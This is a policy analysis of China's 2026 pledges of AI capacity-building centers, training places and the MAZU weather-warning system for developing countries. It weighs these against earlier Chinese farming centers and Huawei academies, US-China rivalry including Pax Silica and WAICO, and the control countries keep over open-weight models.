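How much this helps depends on the country and on who attends. Forty-two trained officials could staff most of the digital ministry in Dominica, which has fewer than 100,000 people. In Nigeria, which has well over 200 million, they would make little difference unless they taught others. Across all the groupings, 5,000 places come to about one for every million people. The program therefore can't do much about basic digital skills, which more than 95% of people in low-income countries lack, but it could help a fair number of regulators, university lecturers and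 government engineers.

The new promise looks larger than the old one. If each of the ten workshops in the 2024 plan had about 40 participants, one from each of the nearly 40 countries at the first workshop, China was offering about 320 places a year. A thousand would be about three times as many. But this assumes the places are all new. According to Liu, China was already expanding its AI courses for ASEAN, Central Asian and Arab countries in early 2026, and it could count those that continue toward the thousand.

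The Chinese term for the programs, 专题研修培训 (roughly, "themed study and training"), suggests short courses rather than degrees. Xi did not say who would organize them. The commerce ministry would be an obvious choice, since it has long run many of China's courses for foreign officials. The stated tasks of the Nanning and BRICS centers also include training, so some of the 5,000 places could be at the centers, and the two promises would then overlap.

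Some of the doubts about short courses come from within China. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a report by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, argues that cooperation should go beyond buying equipment, getting access to platforms and "short-term training". It says cooperation should also build local computing infrastructure, permanent systems for developing talent, models for languages with little digital text, and tools for testing safety. The report generally gives strong support to China's AI diplomacy.

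### What MAZU does and where it runs

The China Meteorological Administration, the national weather service, developed MAZU and named it after the Chinese sea goddess who protects sailors. At the port of Doraleh in Djibouti, dockworker Mohamed Ali now gets extreme weather warnings 24 hours ahead, by text message and on electronic displays, according to Wang's commentary for China News Service. Text messages suit countries where few people are online because they work on the cheapest phones.

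MAZU was running in at least four countries by autumn 2026. An article on the website of China's National Bureau of Statistics lists Pakistan, Djibouti and Nigeria, and Xinhua has reported that Ethiopia uses it. Côte d'Ivoire and China have signed a memorandum on weather cooperation and agreed on six joint projects. An official from Côte d'Ivoire's weather service said that seeing MAZU demonstrated at WAIC had made him more confident about the projects.

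The target of 30 countries is a quarter of the number in the six groupings. Xi did not say whether countries already using the system count toward it. If they do, China needs 26 more in five years, which seems easily achievable because one national weather service can supply the system to another.

MAZU is the easiest of the three promises to check, and it could save lives fairly soon. A good test would compare its warnings with the storms that followed, including false alarms, and count how many people were warned in time to act. One dockworker's story isn't enough evidence. It is also uncertain how much capacity the system builds. MAZU gives a weather service a valuable tool, but if only engineers in Beijing can update the model or correct its errors, the service still depends on them. Training local forecasters to adjust it with data from their own weather stations would come closer to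 what Chinese officials mean by capacity building.

### The UN-backed network launched in Geneva

Institutions from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean launched another project with a similar purpose in Geneva on July 5, 2026, twelve days before Xi's speech. The project, called the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, took nearly two years to prepare. Representatives of 19 countries and organizations signed its cooperation framework, according to the Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva*. The network plans to develop training programs, promote open computing infrastructure and share knowledge.

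The network links existing institutions, many of them in the regions that need help, under a common framework they have signed, while Xi's centers are so far a Chinese project without signed partners. An African university could join the network as a member and offer its own courses, whereas the July pledge treats it only as a possible beneficiary. The network's weakness is funding for computers. It has 19 signatures, but the Shanghai government's account of the launch gives no budget.

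The two projects are connected through Shanghai, where Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance is a founding member of the network and helped coordinate its creation. Over the previous year, the Fudan center had also run courses on AI ethics, security and international cooperation for officials and researchers from the Global South. On July 17, the day of Xi's speech, it held a forum at WAIC with a roundtable on the "Global AI Capacity Development Network", which appears to be the same network under a shorter name. Representatives of several member institutions attended, according to the center's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026).

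The cooperation centers and the network are linked through people and institutions, but there is no sign of a formal link. Xi did not mention the network in the speech, and neither the Shanghai government nor the Fudan center has said that the cooperation centers will join it. Joining would make sense. For example, the center in Nanning could share its Lao and Khmer language data with other members, and universities in the network could check whether the center's projects work.

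Africa may also get centers from elsewhere. In 2025, an initiative under South Africa's G20 presidency planned five AI innovation centers across the continent, according to Yao et al. They are supposed to work on agriculture, health care and education, much the same fields as an application center. If they open, the African Union will have reason to ask what a Chinese center would add.

### Which needs have an instrument

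The table compares the main needs identified by the World Bank and Yao et al. with what China and the Geneva network have offered. It adds a row for money because a country with every other plan in place may still be unable to buy or maintain a system.

| Need | What is on offer | What no instrument covers |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 5,000 training places; some training at the centers | Basic digital skills; long courses for engineers |
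| Computing power | Remote use of computers in Nanning, for ASEAN; general plans in the Geneva network | A promised amount of computing; machines in the poorest countries |
| Local data and languages | ASEAN language data in Guangxi; general promises since 2024 | A named body for African or Arabic languages |
| Institutions and safety testing | Courses for officials; WAICO as a forum | Staff and laboratories for national regulators |
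| Internet access and electricity | General support in the 2024 and 2025 plans | Any specific project in Xi's speech |
| Money to buy and maintain systems | Nothing specific | Grants or cheap loans for users |

Leaving money aside, the centers cover skills best and internet access and electricity worst. It would be unfair to expect an AI center to build power lines, and Chinese companies build a lot of telecom and energy infrastructure in developing countries under other programs. But nobody has tied that work to the centers, so a center could end up recommending systems to hospitals that regularly lose power.

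For computing and data, China's most useful contribution may be open-weight models, which Xi did not include among the three promises. Chinese companies publish many of these models, and anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Users had downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). That total presumably includes repeat and automated downloads, and many of the users must be in rich countries or in China. Still, the World Bank sees open models as a way for poorer countries to adapt AI to their own languages without starting from nothing.

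Malaysia has used Chinese technology to build its own AI capacity. According to Yao et al., a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips with open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and a national AI laboratory has adapted models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. They describe this as part of the country's pursuit of "sovereign" AI. Malaysia had the engineers, data centers and money to do it. Laos and Malawi could download the same models, but they have far fewer engineers and data centers and far less money. A cooperation center could make the most difference there, by lending engineers and paying for computing time until a local team could manage without that help.

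How to fund AI capacity building remains unsettled, including at the UN. The secretary-general has written a report on "innovative voluntary financing options" for this work, and the UN planned meetings with partners in late 2025 to discuss next steps. A voluntary fund would depend on what governments and companies chose to give. China could settle part of the question for its own centers by saying how much it will spend on each one, and whether users in the partner countries will receive grants or loans, or be charged.

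## Have earlier Chinese centers and training programs left lasting skills?

Earlier Chinese centers have taught useful skills, but mostly to small numbers of people, and most of those that researchers have studied closely have struggled to cover their own costs. This history is the best available evidence about the AI cooperation centers, because most of them don't exist yet and Nanning's contract counts don't show what anyone abroad has learned.

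China has used this form of aid before. In 2006 it promised Africa a set of centers where Chinese experts would demonstrate farming technology, train local people to use it and help Chinese companies find business.

### How China set up its farming centers

China first promised ten agricultural technology demonstration centers, then raised the number to 20 in 2009. Jiang, Harding and colleagues (2016), in *Chinese agriculture technology demonstration centres in Southern Africa*, counted at least 23 by 2012, of which China had finished only 14. The other nine were still at the study, agreement or construction stage. Later totals are also hard to interpret. China Daily reported in 2022 that 23 African countries had centers, while Duke Kunshan University, a Chinese-American university near Shanghai, put the number launched at 14.

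China spent about 40 million yuan (roughly $6 million) building and equipping a typical center, while the host country supplied land, water and electricity. The host government then became the owner. For the next three years, a Chinese company or institute ran the center, and China paid most of the costs. After that, the center was supposed to cover its costs through its own sales while continuing to do research and train farmers.

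China usually paired the host country with a Chinese province, as it later paired ASEAN with Guangxi. A company from Guangxi ran the center in Ethiopia.

The planners knew that earlier Chinese farm projects in Africa had usually fallen into disrepair soon after the Chinese experts went home. In the official scoring system for the new centers, they gave sustainability 45% of the marks, three times as much as diplomatic influence. The self-funding stage was their main answer to the problem.

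### What happened in Mozambique and Tanzania

Jiang and colleagues visited the center in Mozambique and interviewed ten people about it between 2013 and early 2015. China's commerce ministry had ranked the center first among 15, so it was a favorable case. More than 700 farmers, technicians and officials took courses there in its first two years. Chinese and Mozambican staff said that some farmers had more than doubled their output. But the researchers could not interview the farmers, who lived all over the country, and the center had no money for systematic follow-up. It also trained none of the government's extension officers, whose job is to visit farmers and advise them, so the lessons had no obvious way to spread.

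The center made some profit from its crops, but not enough to cover its costs. China had given $2 million for the first phase of training and technical work, according to *Chinese Government provides $2 million grant for First Phase*, a record from AidData, a US research group that tracks Chinese aid. To replace that money, the center would have needed an annual profit of about $13,000 from each of its 50 hectares, far more than rice or maize can earn.

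Staffing was also a problem. The Chinese side asked Mozambique to send at least three people to work at the center, but by late 2013 none had come. Mozambique later requested another three years of Chinese support. TechnoServe, an American nonprofit, has also worked to build the center's capacity, according to its page *Agricultural Technology Demonstration Center*. The center therefore continued after its first grant ended, but with more outside help.

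The Chinese companies did rather better. The operators of at least eight centers set up separate farm businesses in their host countries, and the Mozambican center advised other Chinese investors on where to plant and which rice to grow.

The most detailed evidence about what farmers did with their training comes from Dakawa, a rice-growing village in Tanzania. Makundi spoke to 39 farmers there in 2015, as well as managers and officials, for *Diffusing Chinese rice technology in rural Tanzania* (2017). The sample was not representative. All 39 farmers knew about the center, but 27 knew it offered training, while 32 knew about its other services, such as selling eggs. Of the 23 farmers whose individual answers Makundi could separate, 12 had attended a training session or demonstration, and one had received a visit from a Chinese expert.

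The center's own figures give a different impression. *Farming centers expand crop yields, offer training* (Hou and Liu, 2015) reports that its director, Chen Hualin, said in late 2015 that it had trained about 1,200 technicians and farmers on site and 2,450 farmers in the community. Both accounts can be true, since a typical course lasted one day and the center could train many people without changing how most of them farmed.

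Farmers lacked money more than information. All 39 had heard of the four growing techniques Makundi asked about, and only seven named the center as their sole source for any of them. Nine had used more fertilizer on the center's advice, but less than it recommended. One farmer said the Chinese standard would take 20 bags a season on a two-acre plot, which was too expensive. Farmers preferred the approach of NAFAKA, a US-funded project that trained volunteers to teach their neighbors on ordinary fields and helped people get loans. But NAFAKA had $34 million for seven regions, and a center that cost $6 million to build could hardly have offered the same.

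Dakawa's most impressive product, a Chinese hybrid rice, never reached the market. It yielded an average of 12 tons per hectare in Tanzanian trials, but by the end of 2015 the center had no license to sell the seed. Pepa, a geographer who did fieldwork in Tanzania in March 2020, found that the seed still lacked approval, nine years after China finished the building. A brochure listed 11 Chinese experts at the center, but only two were living there. The pandemic may partly explain the difference. It also closed the center to visitors, so Pepa interviewed its staff remotely.

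The business stage went badly as well. In 2015 the director said the center was unprofitable even after expanding its vegetable fields. Tanzania was partly to blame because it had not built the irrigation link it had promised to the nearby river. The center had to pump water from a deep borehole instead.

A North Korean project in the same village had more lasting results. In the 1980s North Korea set up a joint laboratory with Tanzania, where researchers from both countries bred a rice variety called TXD 306. The partnership ended in the early 1990s, but Tanzania kept the research station, and farmers in Dakawa's irrigation scheme were still planting TXD 306 in 2015. By 2020 the Chinese center was helping to improve its yields. Pepa describes TXD 306 as a local variety, which suggests that the transfer of technology succeeded.

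### A fish center that South Africa took over

The center at Gariep Dam in South Africa, which teaches freshwater fish farming, has lasted under local control. South Africa already had a state hatchery on the site before China paid for the upgrade. The preliminary agreements left out the business stage and called for the Free State province's agriculture department to take over the center in 2017 and pay all its costs.

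That is more or less what happened. In June 2017 the national agriculture department was about to take full control, according to OFM News' *Aquaculture centre handed over to SA* (2017). Van Niekerk and Moloi, who studied the center's work with farmers, describe the provincial department as its operator. In October 2024 the province invited bids to repair the fishponds, and it has since awarded the contract, according to the Free State Department of Agriculture and Rural Development's tender notice, *Renovation, repair and upgrade of existing fishponds at Aquaculture Technology Demonstration Centre* (2024). The ponds evidently needed work, but the province was willing to pay for it seven years after the handover.

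Even when a center survives, farmers may not keep using the skills it taught them. In 2014 the center trained 100 small-scale farmers from six government-backed fish farms, along with 65 advisers and technicians. The farmers told Jiang and colleagues that they had learned how water temperature affects fish growth. But the heating systems on their farms had been broken for months, so the fish stayed small.

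### Did the centers raise national harvests?

Lin and Cui's statistical study, *South-South cooperation and food security* (2024), is much more positive than the fieldwork. It used crop data for African countries from 2000 to 2018 and found that the centers increased production. Roughly speaking, they compared crops the centers worked on with other crops, before and after the centers opened, and in countries with and without them. This removes, for example, the effect of a good year for all crops in one country. The gains were larger where Chinese state-owned companies ran the centers.

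The centers alone probably could not have had a large effect on national harvests. Makundi reports that the Dakawa center trained more than 900 farmers between 2011 and 2014. If each had two hectares and raised yields from the 4 tons per hectare typical on their farms to the 7 tons the center got from the same local rice, the extra 5,400 tons would be about 0.4% of Tanzania's rice harvest. Either the techniques spread far beyond the trainees, or something else, such as Chinese investment in the same crops, accounts for some of the increase. The data also end only a few years after most of the centers lost their operating grants, so they can't show whether the gains lasted.

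### Trade schools and company academies

The Luban Workshops are vocational training centers that China sets up inside existing schools and colleges abroad. The city of Tianjin started the program, and the first workshop opened in Thailand in 2016. China has since opened more than 30, about half of them in Africa. Usually, a Chinese college supplies equipment and course materials and trains the teachers, while the host school provides the building and the students. The workshop in Djibouti teaches railway skills near the Chinese-built line to Addis Ababa.

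This design avoids some of the farming centers' problems because the host school already has teachers, a budget and a reason to continue. But the official Chinese totals count workshops and students. Judging the results would require data on how many graduates found work in their trade and whether the schools could repair or replace the machines.

Independent research on company academies is more useful. Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, reported training 12,000 African students a year in the mid-2010s, according to *Do Huawei’s training Programs and Centers Transfer Skills to Africa?*, a brief from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA). *How Huawei Succeeds in Africa* (Tugendhat, 2020) reports on 2018 interviews with 41 people in Kenya and Nigeria about what the training achieved. Huawei's Nairobi center had four lecturers, all Kenyan, and trained roughly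 1,000 people in 2017, by the company's estimate. It mainly trained customers, subcontractors and resellers who needed to install and run Huawei equipment.

Those skills lasted where someone paid for them. Small Kenyan and Nigerian companies were doing more and more installation and maintenance work for Huawei, and some could eventually compete with it for contracts. University projects did worse. Huawei opened a teaching lab at Strathmore University in Nairobi in 2013, but a technician there told Tugendhat that it had operated for barely more than a year, and by 2018 it was an IT support office. Huawei never started building the $6 million innovation center in Lagos that the press had reported in 2016. Courses from Cisco, an American rival, were better established at the universities because employers asked for Cisco certificates.

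In the study's survey of 51 people, mostly former trainees, 30% said they had used their new skills in a project. This is the study's most favorable figure but also its least reliable, because Huawei sent out the questionnaire and controlled the mailing list. After further interviews up to 2021, Tugendhat concluded that the centers had not passed on any significant amount of the knowledge Kenya or Nigeria would need to move into more advanced telecom work. The same was true of other foreign suppliers, since they also kept research at home. Tugendhat thinks both governments could have bargained for more.

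### The Beijing course for African AI lecturers

In April 2026, university lecturers from ten African countries went to Beijing to learn how to teach AI computing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, runs the program with Peking University and a research council of the African Union. The program is the closest AI equivalent to the older ones, and its organizers have avoided one of the mistakes made in Mozambique by training people whose job is to teach others. *AI Compute Faculty Development Initiative*, a notice from the Ghanaian university KNUST, calls the participants "seed teachers."

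The lecturers studied how processors work, how to make programs run efficiently on them, and how to train a model on many machines at once. They practiced on FlagOS, the academy's open-source software for running AI on different makes of chip, according to *Can China-Africa AI cooperation turn access into local capability?* (Wang, 2026), an article for the state-run China Economic Net. Lin Yonghua, the academy's chief engineer, said the aim was to pool idle or underused hardware so that universities in developing countries could use it.

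In May one of the lecturers, Kedir Yassin Hussen, spent six days teaching colleagues and students at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. Some other participants had begun teaching by July, according to Khaled Ghedira, the research council's vice-chair, and the organizers have invited applications for a second group. The account of the Gondar course comes from the FlagOS project and doesn't give the number of students or describe what they could do afterward. The course also ran on FlagOS computing resources, so it isn't clear whether Gondar could repeat it alone.

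Fitsum Assamnew Andargie, who leads an AI lab at Addis Ababa University, said his students started on laptops and free online services. When the lab opened its own servers to them, demand rose quickly, and the lab needed procedures for sharing computing time and staff to manage the users. He also said researchers spent more time on experiments than on turning results into services other people could use. A center that donated servers without paying for an administrator would face the same staffing problem within months.

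Ghedira said the training would need long-term partnerships to keep it going, and African institutions would have to take ownership of it. The academy had signed agreements with some African universities and was negotiating others. It matters a good deal whether these agreements cover salaries and computing time or only further visits.

### What separated the centers that lasted

| Center | Who paid after the first years | Who ran it | Latest known state |
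|---|---|---|---|
| Rice research station, Dakawa | Tanzania | Tanzania | Working in 2020 |
| Fish center, Gariep Dam | South Africa | Free State province | Pond repair contract awarded after a 2024 tender |
| Chinese rice center, Dakawa | The center, from its own sales | Chinese company, with Tanzania's agriculture ministry | Unprofitable in 2015; two resident Chinese experts in 2020 |
| Chinese farming center, Mozambique | Own sales planned; Mozambique asked for more Chinese support | Chinese company | Received outside help from TechnoServe |
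| Huawei lab, Strathmore University | No lasting funder | Huawei | Closed after about a year |

The clearest difference is that a local public body ran and paid for the first two. But there are only five cases, and South Africa is much richer than Tanzania or Mozambique. Projects can also fail under local ownership. After Tanzania's state farming company collapsed in 1996, the irrigated rice fields at Dakawa lay abandoned for about ten years, until a farmers' cooperative took them over and restored two-thirds of them.

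Staffing also made a difference. Years before the handover, Gariep had five full-time posts for South Africans, including a deputy manager. The South Africans worked under Chinese managers, which was a weakness, but it meant some local people knew how the center ran.

These lessons about money and staff apply fairly directly to AI. A center that must support itself will look for customers who can pay, and a rural clinic may be as short of money as a farmer who can't afford fertilizer. Trainees also need equipment to use what they learn. An AI engineer without access to a processor is in much the same position as a fish farmer with a broken heater. Even if the teaching is excellent, people who take the 5,000 training places Xi promised could find themselves unable to use their skills.

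AI is less comparable to farming as a technology, because a good way of planting rice stays useful for decades, while an AI course can be out of date in a year or two and servers need replacing after perhaps five. An AI center would therefore need a continuing budget for new equipment and retraining, even after a successful handover. It might also lose its best people faster, since a good programmer can work remotely for a foreign company, while a trained farmer usually stays on the farm.

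AI has an advantage because people can copy it cheaply. Kedir could bring open-source software home and pass it on, while farmers in Dakawa waited years for seed that only one Chinese company could supply. Some AI products, especially in medicine, will still need official approval, so a center that wants to introduce a diagnostic system should probably start the approval process before it builds a showroom.

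## What do China and the recipient countries stand to gain or lose?

China is likely to gain customers, influence over technical standards and diplomatic goodwill from the centers, at a fairly low cost. Partner countries could get cheap AI tools, some training and a stronger bargaining position with American suppliers. They also risk losing control over systems that their hospitals, ports and ministries come to rely on. That risk depends more on whether a country runs the technology itself, rents it or buys it as a finished product than on whether the supplier is Chinese.

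Chinese officials and some partner governments describe the plan as development aid. Several Western analysts see it as a way to win markets and diplomatic support, and some also expect it to make poorer countries dependent on Chinese technology. All of this could be true, since a training course can teach useful skills and also produce engineers who prefer Huawei.

### How far the centers are aid

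Xi presented the pledge as a matter of fairness. Ng and Chan reported that he said closer partnerships could help prevent "historical injustice in AI". Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, argues in the site's forum that an offer to protect countries from being shut out of the AI economy probably matters wherever there is no leading AI lab, which is most of the world.

Costigan, however, doubts that China would put other countries' diversity ahead of its own politics. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Xi praised this kind of cultural independence in the speech, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's project.

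The training places and the weather-warning system look most like aid, because poorer countries would struggle to buy them. The centers look more commercial. The results reported for Nanning are mostly deals signed with Chinese companies, and China has announced no fund to help foreign users pay. Wang Jicai, who heads the secretariat of the China-ASEAN Expo, told Xinhua that AI had been a "show" at the previous year's expo and was now a "shopping mall". Trade can help poor countries too, but it mainly serves buyers who have money.

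### What China gets in return

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls the popularity of Chinese open-source tools a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on the Chinese "stack", the layered set of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Schaefer argues in the DigiChina forum that the opportunity is especially large because the United States offers few cheap, open alternatives. Once a country's engineers have trained on one stack and its hospitals keep records in formats that suit it, switching becomes expensive.

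However, free models do little to lock in customers, because anyone can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips and pay China nothing. The centers would strengthen China's position if they turned users of free models into buyers of Chinese chips, cloud services and maintenance, which is roughly the purpose of the company alliance in Nanning.

The diplomatic benefits are harder to measure. Basu describes China's technology exports and its work at the UN as "two sides of the same coin": the exports increase China's material power, and the diplomacy gives legitimacy to its view that states should control AI. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group sees WAICO as China's response to American coalition-building. He told Nikkei that China can present itself as the more stable partner while US export controls on Anthropic's Claude models remain uncertain.

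Partner governments haven't given China much support so far. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries used Chinese AI products selectively without endorsing China's new institutions. That is now partly out of date, since 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in July and others followed. Schaefer finds this offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts at technology governance, but still wanted to see a broader range of countries sign up. Many governments will probably accept the training without committing their votes to China.

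### What the United States offers

The main American alternative is Pax Silica, a coalition the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. By late June 2026 it had 24 members, according to IANS's *PaxSilica alliance expands to 24 countries* (2026). At least six also belong to groupings on Xi's list: India, the Philippines, Kazakhstan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Argentina.

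Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the coalition, calls it a "two-way street" and wants it to produce tangible projects. These include $50 million for an AI logistics platform in Panama, an economic security zone in the Philippines and a manufacturing course developed with Stanford University. In November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration, which creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Washington has also proposed a $250 million fund, though Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) says it is unclear how the government would finance and monitor it.

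Washington has published some dollar figures, while China has published none for the centers. But the U.S. money is mostly for supply chains, so it might help a port in Panama a good deal and a clinic in Malawi hardly at all.

Separately, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to promote exports of packages of American chips, data centers, models and applications, with help from government loans and diplomacy. Basu recounts that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack". Schaefer attributes the same aim to China, though Krishnan stated it more openly than China has.

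The United States has also limited China's access to the most advanced chips since 2022, and it requires licenses for sales to many other countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world, but the same month it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break US export rules. A center that supplied Huawei chips could therefore create a legal problem for its users. US export controls have also left China short of advanced chips, which may be one reason Xi promised training places but no fixed amount of computing power.

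#### The security argument and Xi's objection

American officials argue that countries can no longer separate economic security from national security, according to *US Shifts AI Strategy*, an article on the Indian news site NewKerala. The chips and models that run a hospital system can also help design weapons, and a country that depends on a rival for them is vulnerable in a crisis. Helberg has also described a wider goal of blocking China's Belt and Road Initiative, its program of building infrastructure abroad. He told Politico, in remarks quoted in Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI*, that allies could coordinate to "basically block" the initiative by denying it ports, highways and logistics corridors.

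Anthropic and other American companies accuse Chinese developers of "distillation", which here means training a model on a rival's answers to copy its abilities. Beijing calls the accusation "groundless".

In Shanghai, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. The complaint has some merit, since almost any useful technology has a military use, which a government can cite to justify nearly any restriction. But China makes security arguments too. It has restricted exports of rare-earth metals, and Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to Chinese AI models, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

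#### A letter telling countries to choose

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed the American statement on AI in June. The letter warns them that they can't belong to both Pax Silica and Beijing's competing framework, according to the Reuters text in The Jerusalem Post. It reads, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* points out that the letter never names China.

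The department had not sent the letter by then, and the draft was not a binding decision, according to the Egyptian outlet Al Manassa. It is also unclear whether the letter would affect the centers, since the rival framework is evidently WAICO, which has no announced link to them. Still, a cautious government might stay away from both WAICO and the centers.

China replied that forcing countries to choose sides would serve nobody's interests. Some Americans are skeptical too. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but doubts that governments already worried about depending on the United States will want to rely on policies that may not outlast President Trump. Experts cited in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) criticize the U.S. government for deciding on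 access to advanced models "on the fly" and for paying too little attention to the spread of Chinese open models.

#### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States are also discussing AI directly. They agreed to a dialogue around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 and held the first session in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the new dialogue was under way. Neither side had announced any results by early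 December.

The US and China have agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, not aid to developing countries. Safety may be the easiest place to start. Rebecca Arcesati notes in the DigiChina forum that Xi's Shanghai speech contained his first known reference to losing control of AI systems, and Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thinks safety is one of the few areas where the two countries' interests may begin to overlap. Former US officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say talks would also show Washington more about China's advances and weaknesses. If the talks go well, third countries may feel less pressure to choose between the US and China, but nothing agreed so far would change what they can buy.

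### What partner governments want

Officials in the partner regions mostly welcome Chinese help and ask for a bigger role in it. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, said in September that innovation could drive growth but should take sustainable development into account, and called for deeper cooperation so that more groups benefit. His remarks were friendly but committed ASEAN to very little. Budi Prawara, who leads electronics and informatics research at Indonesia's national research agency, told Xinhua he wanted a partnership that goes "beyond technology itself".

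Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, had not joined WAICO by the end of July but wants China's help. Johnson Tamunopreye Bareyi, director of e-government at its communications ministry, called China a global leader in AI and said Nigeria wanted to build local capacity in people and infrastructure, according to Wang's article for China Economic Net. Nigeria's AI strategy calls for affordable local computing power, but when the reporter asked how much the country had, Bareyi pointed to a training program for technical workers and gave no figure. The first group in the Beijing course for African lecturers included no Nigerian university.

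At a media forum in Beijing in August, Sierra Leone's information minister, Chernor Abduli Bah, praised Chinese expertise but said the aim was "to be part of the process of creating AI models", so that the models respond to his country's needs, according to Xinhua's *AI drives China-Africa media collaboration* (2026). An "application" center could meet that aim only if local staff helped collect the data and train the models. At the same forum, Nomsa Lebogang Chabeli, who runs South Africa's public broadcaster, said AI could overcome language barriers but also warned of its dangers in the media.

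Chinese state outlets reported all of these remarks, mostly from events in China, where guests tend to be polite. Governments' actions are better evidence, and several governments deal with both sides.

Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO because it needs technology from both the United States and China and wants a say in the rules, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Its critical minerals, which Washington wants, give it more room to refuse than most countries have. Others have asked it to pick a side, according to Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO*.

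India has joined Pax Silica and, as of July, had stayed out of WAICO. It is wary of foreign AI services in general. In January 2025 its finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on office devices. That same week, India's technology minister said the country would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers. India was rejecting a foreign service but accepting a model it could run itself.

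Brazil did sign WAICO's agreement. At the BRICS summit in July 2025, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. He probably had American companies in mind, but his argument applies equally to a Chinese monopoly. Neither India nor Brazil appears to have taken a public position on the centers themselves.

The Gulf states have done best out of the US-China rivalry. Qatar and the Emirates joined Pax Silica early in 2026, and Helberg said Gulf partners would have to apply "very specific, pretty strict standards", in remarks republished by MEXC. Yet Baidu's driverless taxis have carried passengers in Dubai since April, and Zayed University teaches Huawei's AI courses as part of its degrees, according to Xinhua's Arabic service. Saudi Arabia is also deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing large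 American partnerships, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026). These countries can bargain because they can pay, which few members of the African Union can do.

### How much control a country keeps

A recent Saudi deal shows how dependence works. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, commissioned an Arabic language model from the Shanghai company MiniMax and announced it on September 3 (HUMAIN, 2026). The contract was commercial and outside the cooperation centers, but a center could well arrange similar projects for other languages.

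MiniMax further trained its own open-weight model, M3, on more than a trillion tokens (pieces of words) of Arabic text, according to the announcement in GDN Online. The result, humain-m3, averaged 89.37% on seven Arabic tests and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026). Humain already had its own family of Arabic models, ALLAM, so humain-m3 isn't the first Arabic model. Humain offers humain-m3 through its own platform.

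The table compares three ways for a country to use Chinese AI.

| Question | Runs an open-weight model itself | Rents a Chinese cloud | Buys a finished system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier cut it off? | Not the copy already downloaded | Yes | Often, by ending updates or repairs |
| Who can see the data? | The user, if its machines are secure | Possibly the cloud company too | Depends on the contract and on whether the system reports back |
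| Who can change the model? | The user, with enough skill | The user, within limits the company sets | Mostly the supplier |
| What must the country provide? | Chips, power and engineers | Money and a good connection | Money and trained operators |

**Running the model** gives a country the most control but is also the most demanding option. Humain's model has 428 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they fill about 856 gigabytes, so loading the model at full precision takes a server with around eight of the best AI chips. Compression would reduce that but with some loss of quality. Saudi Arabia can afford many such servers, but most universities in Malawi or Laos probably can't afford one.

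The license also limits how recipients can use M3. Anyone can use it free for non-commercial purposes. A company needs written permission if its products based on M3 earn more than $20 million a year, even if it has retrained the model, and smaller commercial users must notify MiniMax. The license forbids military use and generating content that breaks "applicable laws", without specifying which country's. The terms for an earlier model, M2.7, were stricter and required MiniMax's written permission for any commercial use. MiniMax could tighten the terms again for the next version, or not release its weights. Schaefer notes that rising training costs make closed models more tempting for Chinese companies.

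Humain planned to release its model's weights in October under MiniMax's license, after safety training. Xinhua's November article on the model doesn't mention a release. Until the weights are public, other Arab countries depend on Humain's platform for access to the model, so they would depend partly on Riyadh.

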